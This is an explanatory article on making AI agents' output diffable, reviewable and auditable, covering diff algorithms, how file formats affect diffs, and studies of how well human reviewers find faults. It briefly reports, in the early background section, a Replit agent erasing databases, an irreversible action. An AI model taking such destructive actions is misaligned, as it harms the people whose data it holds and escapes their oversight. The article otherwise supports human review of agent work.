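# Choosing output formats for AI agents that people can diff, review and audit

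## What does it mean for an agent's work to be diffable, reviewable and auditable?

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes several steps with tools, such as editing files, running commands or clicking on a screen, to carry out a task that a person has set. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and excludes programs that only complete a line of code while someone types. When an agent finishes, it usually leaves an artifact, such as a code file, a document, a spreadsheet or a set of configuration values. Sometimes it leaves no file, because its work was to change a setting in a running system.

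Whoever is responsible for an agent's work needs a way to check it, and the format of the work limits what they can check. One proposal is to have agents deliver text wherever possible, so that software can list every change and a person can read the list. This list is called a diff, and it shows what was added and removed between two versions of an artifact. A text-based format is one that a person can open and read as plain characters, such as source code, Markdown, HTML, or YAML (a common notation for settings).

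An artifact is diffable if software can list the differences between two versions in a form that people can use. Reviewing a change means examining it, usually before it takes effect, and deciding whether to accept it. Auditing happens afterwards and means reconstructing who or what made a change, when, on whose authority and with what result. *Audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the record behind an audit as chronological and "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of what led up to an event and what came of it.

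An agent's work can have some of these properties without the others. Two copies of a file in a folder are diffable, but nobody can audit the change because nothing in them shows who made the newer one or why. A designer can review a new slide deck by comparing it with the old one, even if no tool lists the differences. A system log may show an auditor when a change was made and which account made it, but omit the old value. An agent with permission to edit a project's files directly can leave a complete diff and record of a change that nobody reviewed.

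### Where the practice comes from

Programmers adopted this way of working early because their code was already text. *How the rise of the universal editor changed file formats*, an essay on the history of data storage, attributes the use of text for code largely to convenience, since every computer had tools to edit text and a new programming language needed no new ones. Configuration files stayed text for much the same reason, as they were small, numerous and rarely edited. Many other kinds of data moved to non-text formats, which take less space and load faster.

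In *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*, Hunt and McIlroy (1976) presented diff, a program that reports the differences between two files as a minimal list of line changes. They built it to vet new versions of "computer-maintained or computer-generated documents", so checking machine-written text was one of its original uses.

Version control systems record changes over time, so people can return to an earlier version or see who last modified something that is now causing trouble. Git's *About Version Control* traces these systems from RCS, which kept the differences between versions on one machine, through systems with a central server, such as Subversion, to systems such as Git, in which every participant has a copy of the full history. In Git, a saved point in that history is called a commit.

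Code review became a routine built around these histories. Today it often takes the form of a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. In the process that GitHub's *About pull requests* describes, a contributor creates a branch, which is an isolated copy of the project, commits changes there, opens the pull request, and discusses it with reviewers. Reviewers see the commits, the diff, the results of automated tests, and a summary of what still blocks merging.

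The same habits later spread to servers and networks under the name infrastructure as code. NIST defines this as managing an organisation's IT through machine-readable configuration files instead of "interactive configuration tools", such as settings pages that people click through.

An agent often has to choose its output format, which human programmers rarely had to do. Asked for a budget, it might write a text file, generate a workbook, or click through an accounting website. Its mistakes can also be serious. Dhanorkar and colleagues point to errors that enter working systems unnoticed, and to irreversible ones, such as a Replit agent's erasure of databases. They also note that rules like the EU AI Act require human oversight on the assumption that it is feasible, without close examination of what it looks like in practice.

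Oversight of an agent can be divided into setting limits before it starts, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing what it has done. Diffs mainly help with review, where developers still report difficulty with agent-written code.

### One wrong fee in three places

Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery to either Austria or Belgium. The owner tells an agent to raise the Austrian fee to 7 euros, and the agent mistakenly raises the Belgian fee too. What the owner can learn about the Belgian fee depends on where the shop keeps its prices.

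Many shops set their delivery rates on an admin web page. Shopify's *Setting up shipping and order fulfillment*, for example, describes a settings page for this. The agent opens the page, types two numbers and saves. There is no file to compare, and unless someone is watching the screen, customers may see the new Belgian fee before the owner does.

Afterwards, the owner can partly audit the change in Shopify's activity log but can't diff it, because Shopify doesn't promise to show the old value. The newer version of the log gives the date, the action, the actor and the thing that changed, plus the changed fields when that information is available. It doesn't cover every action, and some changes, often bulk updates from apps, have no recorded actor. An agent working in the owner's own logged-in browser would presumably show up as the owner. Owners can't export the entries, and Shopify suggests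 screenshots or handwritten notes to anyone who needs a record for compliance.

If the fees are in an Excel workbook (.xlsx), how easily a reviewer can check the changes depends largely on how the agent edited the file. Git's ordinary comparison doesn't help, because it treats office files as binary and doesn't compare them line by line. In the Git handbook's example, comparing two versions of a Word document produces only a message that the binary files differ.

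Excel's own change history does much better. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* describes a pane that lists who changed which cell, when, and what the cell held before, going back 365 days. An owner who opened the pane could see both fees go from 5 to 7 about as clearly as in any diff.

But the pane works well only when people edit in a current version of Excel. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, Excel may empty the pane when someone uploads or replaces the file, and edits made through code may lack their previous values. Some agents work this way. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) describes giving Claude models a private computer environment, where they write and run code and then return a finished workbook. An owner who replaces the old workbook with this one may find the fees neatly laid out but no record of the changes in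 the pane.

The inside of an .xlsx file is mostly text, but changes to that text can be hard to review. The Library of Congress' *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5* describes a ZIP package of parts written in XML, a text markup language, which anyone can open by changing the file's extension to .zip. The sheet's part holds the numbers, but the words may be stored in a separate part, with only a pointer to them in the cell. If a cell changed from "Austria" to "Belgium", a line-by-line comparison of the sheet could show only a 5 becoming a 7.

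Now suppose that the shop reads its fees from a text configuration file under version control. A diff puts a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one:

```
 delivery_fee_eur:
   austria:
-    standard: 5.00
+    standard: 7.00
   belgium:
-    standard: 5.00
+    standard: 7.00
```

The Belgian change is easy to see, but it looks as legitimate as the Austrian one. Only someone who knows the instruction can tell which pair of lines is the mistake. If the agent submitted its work as a pull request, the owner can catch the mistake before any customer pays the wrong fee.

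The record of a change can also be good. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that each commit by the Copilot agent names Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. Each commit is also signed and links to the session log, so an auditor can trace why the agent made the change. Little of this comes from the text format itself, though. An agent could edit the same file in place on a server without version control and leave no record of the change beyond the new numbers.

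### Four choices that look like one

The web page, the workbook and the configuration file differ in more than file type. Anyone setting up an agent makes four choices that are easy to treat as one.

| Choice | What it settles | Options in the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface for acting | How the agent operates the software | Clicking on the admin page; running commands or code |
| Storage format | The form in which the result lasts | The shop's database; an .xlsx workbook; a YAML file |
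| Edit format | The form in which the model writes its change | The whole file again; a passage to find and its replacement |
| Reviewer's view | What a person sees when checking | Added and removed lines; a table of fees; the checkout page as customers see it |

A GUI (graphical user interface) agent reads the screen and sends clicks and keystrokes. Other agents work through a programmatic interface, using commands, code or structured calls. The type of interface doesn't determine whether an agent leaves text.

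Edits made by clicking on a screen can still produce a text file. Grafana Labs' *Save changes with a pull request* describes how this works in Grafana, a program for drawing monitoring charts. A user edits a page of charts on screen and presses the save button. Grafana stores the page as JSON, a text notation for data, shows a diff of the JSON, and helps open a pull request. The instructions are for people, but a GUI agent pressing the same buttons should produce the same file. Claude's workbooks are the reverse case, since the agent acts entirely through code but produces a binary file.

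Reviewers can also view a file in a different form from the one it is stored in. Grafana Labs' *Grafana dashboards as code* describes how a pull request for a dashboard can include a preview link, so a reviewer can read the JSON or look at the charts. The charts are a rendered view, which is what a person sees after software draws the source text.

Git can convert a Word document to plain text before comparing two versions. According to the Git handbook, the diff then shows a new paragraph but not a change of formatting. Git can compare images in a similar way, but only by their metadata, so a reviewer might learn that an image's width changed from 1,058 to 1,056 pixels but nothing about what it depicts.

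Storing work as text doesn't guarantee a useful diff, either. Git's handbook advises treating a settings file from Xcode, Apple's programming environment, as binary. The file is technically text, but it works as a small database, and diffs of it "generally aren't helpful". For prose, Ink & Switch's *Diff visualizations* says that existing diff views are often noisy and make it hard to see at a glance what has changed.

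The edit format is the least visible of the four. An agent that rewrites the whole fee file might alter the Belgian line while copying it, and one that replaces every "5.00" with "7.00" would alter it because the pattern also matches that line. The owner's diff is identical in both cases because it compares the stored versions and doesn't show how the model produced the new one.

### From a visible change to a stopped fault

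In GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the company argues that working on its platform "adds transparency, with every step happening in a commit". That may well be true, and it still falls short of oversight. For a diff to save the Belgian customers their two euros, four things have to happen in order:

1. The change to the Belgian fee appears in the diff.
2. Someone reads that part of the diff.
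3. The reader recognises the change as a fault.
4. Someone stops the fault, ideally before it takes effect.

An output format directly affects only whether a change appears in the diff, and it doesn't guarantee even that. If an agent edits a configuration file and also changes something on the admin page, the diff shows only the file edit.

The owner is more likely to read the Belgian lines if there is little else to read and they have time. Format helps indirectly, because a clear diff is easier to read, but the owner may still miss two lines among three thousand. To recognise the fault, the owner also has to know that the instruction concerned only Austria, which the diff doesn't show.

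A reviewer's ability to stop a change depends on permissions and procedure. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes that the author must address before merging (GitHub, *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*). A project can also require a set number of approvals (GitHub, *Reviewing changes in pull requests*). A company could require similar approval for changes to a workbook or a live settings page, if its software allowed it.

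The arithmetic is unforgiving. Let p₁ be the probability that a fault appears in the diff, p₂ the probability that someone reads it if it appears, p₃ the probability that the reader recognises it, and p₄ the probability that someone then stops it. Review of the diff stops the fault with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

A perfect format sets p₁ to 1 and, if nothing else changes, leaves P equal to p₂ × p₃ × p₄. As an invented example, if reviewers read half of the faulty lines, recognise half of the faults they read, and stop nine in ten of those they recognise, then P is 0.225. Moving the fees from an admin page with no diff to a text file would then raise P from zero to 0.225, but more than three quarters of the faults would still get past the reviewers.

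## How does a diff show a change, and which formats allow it?

A diff program compares two finished versions of a file, with no record of the edits made between them, and works out a set of deletions and insertions that would turn the old version into the new one. There are always many such sets. For example, deleting the whole old file and inserting the whole new one would be accurate but useless to a reviewer. Diff programs therefore look for the smallest set, which is the quickest to read and usually close to what the editor did.

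### Finding the lines that stayed the same

A diff program first looks for what didn't change by finding the longest common subsequence of the two files, which is the longest list of lines that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then marks the remaining lines of the old file as removed and the remaining lines of the new file as added.

Hunt and McIlroy describe a simple method that finds the length of this list by filling in a table. Let P(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i lines of the old file and the first j lines of the new one. If i or j is 0, there is nothing to match and P is 0. Otherwise:

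- if old line i and new line j are equal, P(i, j) = 1 + P(i−1, j−1);
- if they differ, P(i, j) is the larger of P(i−1, j) and P(i, j−1).

Suppose that the shop's delivery fees take up one line per country, and that the Austrian fee rises from 5 to 7. For the first three countries the table looks like this, with the old lines down the side and the new lines across the top:

| | austria: 7 | belgium: 5 | croatia: 6 |
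|---|---|---|---|
| **austria: 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **belgium: 5** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **croatia: 6** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The answer, 2, is in the bottom right cell. The program works back from there to find the shared lines, which are Belgium's and Croatia's. Filling in a full table for two files of 10,000 lines means computing 100 million cells. Hunt and McIlroy's program avoids most of that work by tracking only the matches that can lengthen the list.

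The same quantity fixes the length of the diff, as Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, explains. Myers calls the set of deletions and insertions an edit script. Let D be the number of lines it deletes and inserts, N and M the line counts of the old and new files, and L the length of the longest common subsequence. The script deletes N − L lines and inserts M − L, so

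D = N + M − 2L.

N and M are fixed, so the longest common subsequence gives the shortest edit script.

Myers's algorithm finds the fewest line deletions and insertions that turn the old file into the new one. It searches for a route across a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step right deletes an old line, a step down inserts a new one, and a diagonal step keeps a line that matches in both files. The algorithm checks whether it can reach the far corner with no deletions or insertions, then with one, then with two, each time extending only the routes that have got furthest. Its running time is at most proportional to (N + M) × D, where N and M are the numbers of lines in the two files and D is the number of deletions and insertions. This is small when someone has changed a few lines of a long file. Git uses this algorithm by default. According to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis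 (2024), so do most code review tools, including GitHub's pull requests, and they apply it line by line.

### Two edits to a six-line file

Here are six fees, written as the entries of a JSON object:

```
"austria": 5,
"belgium": 5,
"croatia": 6,
"denmark": 6,
"estonia": 7,
"finland": 7
```

If an agent raises the Austrian fee to 7, the other five lines still match, so L is 5 and D = 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. The reviewer sees one line with a minus sign and one with a plus sign.

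Now suppose the agent changes no fee but saves the file with a program that writes the entries in reverse order. Every pair of lines is now in the opposite order, so a common subsequence can contain only one line. L is 1, and D = 6 + 6 − 2 = 10. The diff keeps one line and marks five as removed and five as added. The last entry has no comma, so reversing the file also changes the punctuation of two lines, but D is still 10. JSON defines an object as an unordered collection, so most programs that read the file would behave as before.

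It's worse if the agent both raises the Austrian fee and reverses the file. This also gives L = 1 and D = 10, so the diff is exactly as long as it is for the reversal alone. The only sign of the fee change is that the old Austrian line has a 5 and the new one, several lines away, has a 7.

### The shortest diff can still mislead

Two versions of a file often have several shortest diffs between them, and the program picks one. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (Yagi and Hayashi, 2024) gives an example of a poor choice, in which a developer deletes two of the four methods in some Java code and adds comments to the other two. Because Java comments share the same opening and closing marks, Myers' algorithm pairs the comments on the deleted methods with the new comments. The diff then shows a method that the developer did not change as removed and added again.

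That diff is correct, since applying it to the old file gives the new file, but it will mislead a reviewer about what happened. Yagi and Hayashi know of no algorithm that always produces the diff a reader would prefer. They propose letting reviewers click on a bad pairing so the program recomputes the rest. In a simulation on 23 GitHub projects, fewer than four well-chosen clicks fixed 92% of the poor diffs, though no reviewers took part.

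### What makes a format diffable

Most of what a format needs follows from the way L and D work.

A format's lines should be short and mean something on their own. The algorithm treats two lines as either equal or different. If a whole file is on one line, then N = M = 1, and D is 2 whether the change is one comma or a complete rewrite. Many review tools help by highlighting the changed words within a line, but the reader still has to find them. The algorithm can also wrongly pair lines that recur throughout a file, such as a lone closing bracket, as in the Java example.

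The order should be stable, as the example of the reversed fees shows. Each piece of content should also have one canonical written form. If a program re-indents every line of a 500-line file, L falls to 0 and D rises to 1,000, although the content is the same. The file should contain no timestamps, counters or other generated noise, because a program that rewrites 20 such lines at every save adds 40 lines to every diff.

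Few formats meet all of these conditions without help:

| Format | Short, meaningful lines | Stable order | One way to write it | Free of generated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Usually | Yes | Only with a formatter | Yes |
| YAML | Usually | Depends on the program that saves it | No | Usually |
| JSON | Only if spread over many lines | Depends on the program that saves it | No | Usually |
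| Minified HTML | No | Usually | Depends on the tool | Often not |
| Jupyter notebook | For code, but not for images | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Lock file | Short, but partly unreadable | Yes | Nearly | No, it is all generated |
| Zipped office file | It has no usable lines | Depends on the program that saves it | No | No |

YAML and JSON can hold the same settings, but their diffs differ slightly. Adding a seventh country at the end of the JSON list also adds a comma to Finland's line, so D is 3. YAML needs no comma there, so D is 1. But indentation carries meaning in YAML, so two extra spaces can move a setting under a different heading, and some reviewers would miss this because they hide spacing changes to make diffs shorter.

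Minified HTML is a web page from which a program has removed line breaks and spaces so that it loads faster. It is still text that anyone can open, but its diffs are nearly useless, so it is better to review the source it was generated from.

A Jupyter notebook combines code, notes and the results of running the code. It is a JSON file that also records a counter for each run and stores any charts as very long strings of characters. Rerunning a notebook without editing it can easily produce a diff of thousands of characters.

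A package manager, a program that installs software libraries, writes a lock file to record the exact version of every library in a project, usually with a checksum that identifies the file it downloaded. The entries are sorted and the layout hardly varies, so the diffs are precise. But a reviewer who sees one checksum replace another learns only that the library changed, and can't tell from the lock file whether the new library is safe to use.

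Office files are the hardest to diff. Compression scrambles the XML inside them, so a small edit can alter much of the file, and the zip package also stores a date for each part. The current version of the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, represents a diff as old text and new text, which doesn't suit such changes. In a 2026 proposal, benbrandt points out that binary files have no useful text to send, a move has no direct representation, and an empty new text could mean either an empty file or a deleted one. Under the proposal, agents would always send a structured list of the files they added, deleted, modified, moved or copied, so a reviewer would at least know that a workbook had changed. Agents would also send a text diff where one is useful.

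### Cleaning up before the comparison

A formatter is a program that rewrites code or data in one fixed layout, with the same indentation, quotation marks and line breaks every time. If everyone on a project, including the agents, runs the same formatter before saving, layout differences never appear in the diff. Some formatters also sort the entries of a JSON object, which would have left no diff for the reversed fee file. Adopting a formatter usually produces one very large diff at the start, which is best kept in a separate commit.

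Git can do a small part of this job itself. With the right setting, it converts all line endings to one form whenever someone checks a file in. Without that, the same text can differ on every line depending on where someone saved it, because Windows and Unix traditionally mark the end of a line with different characters.

Other repairs leave the file unchanged and convert a copy for the reader. Git's textconv setting does this, which lets Git compare Word documents as plain text. *document the diff driver textconv feature* (King, 2008) added the setting to Git's manual. The conversion goes only one way, so the resulting diff can't be used to update the original document.

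Notebooks have their own diff tools, such as nbdime from the Jupyter project. It compares notebooks cell by cell (a cell is one block of code or notes) and can leave out the counters and results. That removes most of the noise, but a reviewer who hides the results will also miss a chart that has gone wrong.

### Comparing structure instead of lines

Even well-formatted code gives poor diffs when someone moves it. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) gives an example from HikariCP, a Java library for database connections. The diff marks nearly 40 lines, but the developer only inverted one condition and moved a piece of code. The inverted condition matters most, but in the diff it looks no different from the other marked lines.

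A syntax-tree diff can deal with some of this. A parser turns each version of the code into a tree, in which a function contains statements and a statement contains names and values. The tool matches the two trees and lists the insertions, deletions, updates and moves. The trees omit most spacing and line breaks, so reformatting a file usually produces no diff.

How well this works depends on how well the tool matches the two trees. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark of correct matches for 988 commits in Java projects. Of these, 800 fixed bugs and 188 involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They compared their own tool, RefactoringMiner 3.0, with five others:

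| | RefactoringMiner 3.0 | The five other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches found, bug fixes | 99.6% | 98–99% |
| Correct matches found, refactorings | 99.5% | 71–76% |
| Commits with a perfect diff, bug fixes | 89.4% | 68–76% |
| Commits with a perfect diff, refactorings | 82.4% | 6–15% |

These figures count matches between whole statements. On bug fixes, which tend to be small, the tools find nearly the same matches. The other tools do badly on refactorings, where a reviewer most needs help. One reason is that these tools let each piece of old code match only one piece of new code. If a developer replaces three copies of the same lines with one shared function, the tool can match at most one copy to that function and may pair the others with unrelated code.

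The same people made the winning tool and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. Much of the tool's accuracy also comes from built-in knowledge of Java, and others have to redo that work for each new language. *Refactoring Detection in C++ Programs with RefactoringMiner++* (2025) describes a C++ version, which its makers believe is the first public tool of its kind for C++. This kind of detection isn't available for agents that write in a less common language or in YAML.

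It is also unclear whether reviewers like syntax-tree diffs. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten raters to score the output of six tools from 1 to 6. Plain Git averaged 4.61, while GumTree, a well-known syntax-tree tool, averaged only 4.09. Half of the raters were industry engineers, most of whom found GumTree's output hard to understand. The paper notes that GumTree did better in an earlier study, but that study's raters were all researchers and the changes they reviewed were smaller.

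The researchers' own tool, BDiff, scored highest, at 5.73. It compares lines but also detects moved or copied blocks. In one of their examples, a developer moved a three-line block into one branch of a condition and copied it into another, and Git marks 4 lines as deleted and 13 as added. The first author briefed the raters, which may have raised BDiff's score but wouldn't explain why Git beat GumTree.

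Lu and colleagues also had language models write the diffs. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, made mistakes even in simple cases. Current models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use them for this. Git produces a diff in about a twentieth of a second and doesn't rely on any model's judgement, including that of the model whose work is under review.

### Separating moved code from changed code

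Commits often mix refactorings with changes in behaviour, as *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) notes. A refactoring-aware diff tries to separate them so the reviewer can skim the reorganised code and concentrate on the rest.

The best evidence from daily work comes from a field study of RAID (Brito and Valente, 2021), a browser add-on that puts a button next to refactored code in GitHub's ordinary diff. When a reviewer clicks the button, a window shows the old and new versions of the code side by side, however far apart they are in the project, and highlights only the edits made along the way.

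Eight developers at a company that makes software for musical products used RAID for three months and opened 325 pull requests, 84 of which contained refactorings. For moved functions, the median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2. For extractions, where a developer turns part of a function into a new function, it fell from 113 to 55. Reviewers opened 60% of the windows for moved data structures, but only 13% of those for changes to a function's name or inputs, which are easy enough to read in a normal diff.

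All eight developers thought RAID was an improvement. But Brito and Valente counted lines as a proxy for effort, and didn't test whether reviewers found more faults or finished sooner. Of the moves and extractions that the researchers checked by hand, 13% were false alarms, and the detector finds about 80% of refactorings in Go, the language these teams used. False alarms are more worrying than missed refactorings, because they could lead a reviewer to skim code that really did change. A missed refactoring only leaves the reviewer with the ordinary diff.

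Structure also helps when an agent revises its work over many turns. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of how coding agents refactor, notes that line counts can't show whether deleted code later reappears or whether an agent keeps editing the same function. It therefore identifies each function by its name and inputs and tracks it across versions. A reviewer who compares only the first and last versions would miss these intermediate changes.

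### What a correct diff leaves out

Even a diff that pairs every line correctly and has no noise shows only what changed. If the shop's help page also quotes the Austrian delivery fee and the agent forgets to update it, the diff of the fee file still looks correct. Reviewers in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a study of how review tools order files, complained of this problem, saying that files that should have been in a pull request were missing. In the same study, 37.7% of reviewers reported difficulty judging the overall impact of a change that spans several files.

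Faults can also appear in unedited code that relies on the edited part. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that these faults aren't immediately visible in the diff and that reviewers rarely have time to trace them by hand. Earlier research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) similarly found that reviewers' questions are often about the context a change has to fit into.

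Some of the context a reviewer needs is elsewhere in the diff. In *CG-Diff*, Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) examined 15 pull requests in which many of the changed functions call one another. They judged that a reviewer would have to read 110 of the called functions to understand the code that called them. All 110 were in the diff, but 58 were in a different file from the caller. Their tool displays functions grouped by their calls, and seven developers who tried it moved around the changes more directly than in GitHub's view. However, changes outside any function, such as an altered global setting, became easier to overlook.

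A diff also can't show what the program does when it runs. One changed character may slow a program down, or make it fail only on certain inputs. To find out, reviewers have to run both versions and compare them. *Testora* (2025) presents a tool that looks for a test on which the old and new versions behave differently, then uses a language model to judge whether the difference fits the stated purpose of the pull request. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a newer test generator, which found differences in 70 pull requests where rival tools had found none. Testora's classifier flagged seven of them as likely faults, and a manual check confirmed five. Most changes in behaviour are intended, so reviewers given an unfiltered list would have much more to read and would find few extra faults.

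A diff also doesn't show how the output looks. It may show that a column's width went from 40 to 400, but someone has to look at a rendered view to see that the prices have moved off the edge of the page. Text can display differently from how a machine reads it, and review tools now warn about this.

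## How well do people find faults by reading diffs?

Once a fault appears in a diff, a reviewer still has to read that part and recognise what is wrong. The best-known advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. It comes from a study that SmartBear, a company that sells code review tools, finished in 2006. The study looked at a software team at Cisco that used SmartBear's product.

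### The 400-line rule

According to the summary of the study that SmartBear wrote for CM Crossroads, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing program for ten months. They carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. SmartBear reports that defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines, fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. It calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 "the absolute maximum", and advises reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after an hour.

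The company's marketing now makes stronger claims. According to the page for SmartBear's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines, and Bitpipe's summary of the same white paper gives a "yield" of 70–90% for reviewers who keep within the limits. If yield means the share of existing defects that reviewers find, nobody could have calculated it, because the total number of defects in the Cisco code was unknown.

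In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley goes through the study's full report, wary of a sales pitch. The defect records in SmartBear's tool weren't reliable enough to use, so the analysts read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review as a defect, which could presumably include a clearer variable name. They found no defects in 61% of these reviews. The data don't show whether the code in those reviews was good or the reviewers missed what was wrong with it.

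The fall in defect density is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a reviewer finds r defects per hour and spends t hours on a change of n lines. Then

defects found per line = r × t / n.

According to Conley, the study found that r was roughly the same whatever the size of the review, and gave about 15 defects an hour as the rate to expect. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in an hour has a defect density of 75 per 1,000 lines if the review covers 200 lines, 37.5 if it covers 400, and 15 if it covers 1,000. Since n / t is the reading speed, the same formula also produces the study's second finding, that faster reviewers find fewer defects per line.

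This explains the fall in defect density with size only if reviewers read larger changes faster, and Conley reports that the study found no clear relation between speed and size. Small changes can also give extreme densities because they have so few lines. One defect in a 10-line change is 100 per 1,000 lines, and a 1,000-line change would need 100 defects to match it. The Cisco data don't show that reviewers get worse once a change passes 400 lines, but the limit may still be sensible, because few people will spend five hours on a 2,000-line change.

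Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* cites a newer study, from 2025, of 212,687 pull requests, in which 66–75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. This seems to support the rule, but that share depends on how much of the code came in pull requests of that size, and it doesn't measure the chance that a reviewer catches a particular fault.

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the number of sessions across 88 inspections of new code at Lucent Technologies. Neither made a significant difference to how many defects the reviewers found. They didn't know how many defects the code contained in total, so they had to compare defect densities, which they call inaccurate because this assumes that all code is equally faulty.

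Researchers studying reviews at Lucent had hoped to estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers. In the simplest version of that method, if one reviewer finds 10 defects, another finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimate is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. But the Lucent reviewers often found completely different defects, and the formula doesn't work when the overlap is zero. The lack of overlap also hints that each reviewer was missing a lot.

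### What reviewers talk about

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both surveys, 44% of respondents said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing. Yet only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as making code easier to read or removing unused code. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 were about logical errors, mostly simple ones, and only five were about security.

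The 14% doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers found, because they may have found most of them if the code had few. But the interviews suggest that they didn't. Some developers complained that their colleagues looked only for easy errors, and some admitted to looking only for obvious bugs in code they didn't know. The programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than anything else they want from review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. A reviewer can suggest a better variable name without knowing why the change was made, but may need to know the reason to recognise a fault, as with the Belgian delivery fee.

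Small changes should be easier to understand, and some organisations insist on them. Duerschmid summarises a 2018 case study of Google, where the median change is 24 lines and more than 35% of changes touch a single file. More than three quarters of changes have only one reviewer, and the median change gets its final approval in under four hours. Automated tools check the code before a person sees it. These figures show that a very large company can keep changes small and review them quickly, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewers catch.

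In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) examined the review policies of 25 projects and found that contributions have to be small, independent and complete. For example, reviewers don't want a bug fix in the same change as new indentation for a large section of code, even if both are correct.

Reviewers also adapt how they read. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), a study of expert reviewers working on real changes, found that they read opportunistically. In Duerschmid's account of the findings, they read straight through mainly when a change was under about 175 lines. With longer changes, some approved the easy parts first, some looked for the core and worked outwards, and some split the change into chunks.

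Faults spread over several places are particularly hard to hold in mind. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an experiment in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding them. The experiment also found some evidence that people review larger and more complex changes less well, which supports the general idea behind the 400-line rule better than the Cisco graph does.

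### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can plant faults themselves so that they know how many there are to find. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines, without telling them that the study was about security. Each participant's change contained one of two security flaws, chosen at random, both caused by code that doesn't check what a user enters.

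One flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input and the program runs them. Of the 80 reviewers shown this version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other version let users gain by entering a negative number, and only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) noticed. Both flaws were visible in the code on screen and had much the same remedy, but an unchecked number looks like ordinary code and lacks the recognisable pattern of SQL injection, which is a textbook example.

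Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked number. The other 60 still missed the vulnerability in their code, which for 45 of them was the unchecked number.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested instructions more directly by giving 150 participants a 160-line change with two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers can break. One group got no special instructions, a second was told to focus on security, and two more got the security instruction and a checklist.

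| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to think about security made them much more likely to find vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist brought no statistically significant further improvement, which is surprising for the shorter checklist because it contained only items relevant to the change. The paper's headline figure, that the instruction made people "eight times" more likely to find a vulnerability, is a ratio of odds. The share of people who found the weak hash roughly tripled.

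Participants' explanations fit these numbers. Several who had no instructions said they had been looking at other things, such as structure and readability. The most common explanation for missing the weak hash was a lack of knowledge, which an instruction can't fix.

A prompt also directs attention to only one kind of fault. The code in the 2021 experiment also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found in their first review. Nobody found it when they looked again for a vulnerability, and eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. It might help for a shop owner to tell a reviewer "only the Austrian fee should change", but that would do little to help the reviewer find a fault the owner hadn't thought of.

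Someone who reports a planted fault has both read it and recognised it, so these detection rates estimate p₂ × p₃ from the chain of four steps. In the invented example there, that product was 25%. The measured rates without prompting were 3%, 21%, 21%, 52% and 65%, depending on the fault. They come from volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and most people who opened the experiments didn't finish them. Reviewers at work know their project better but may also be more rushed.

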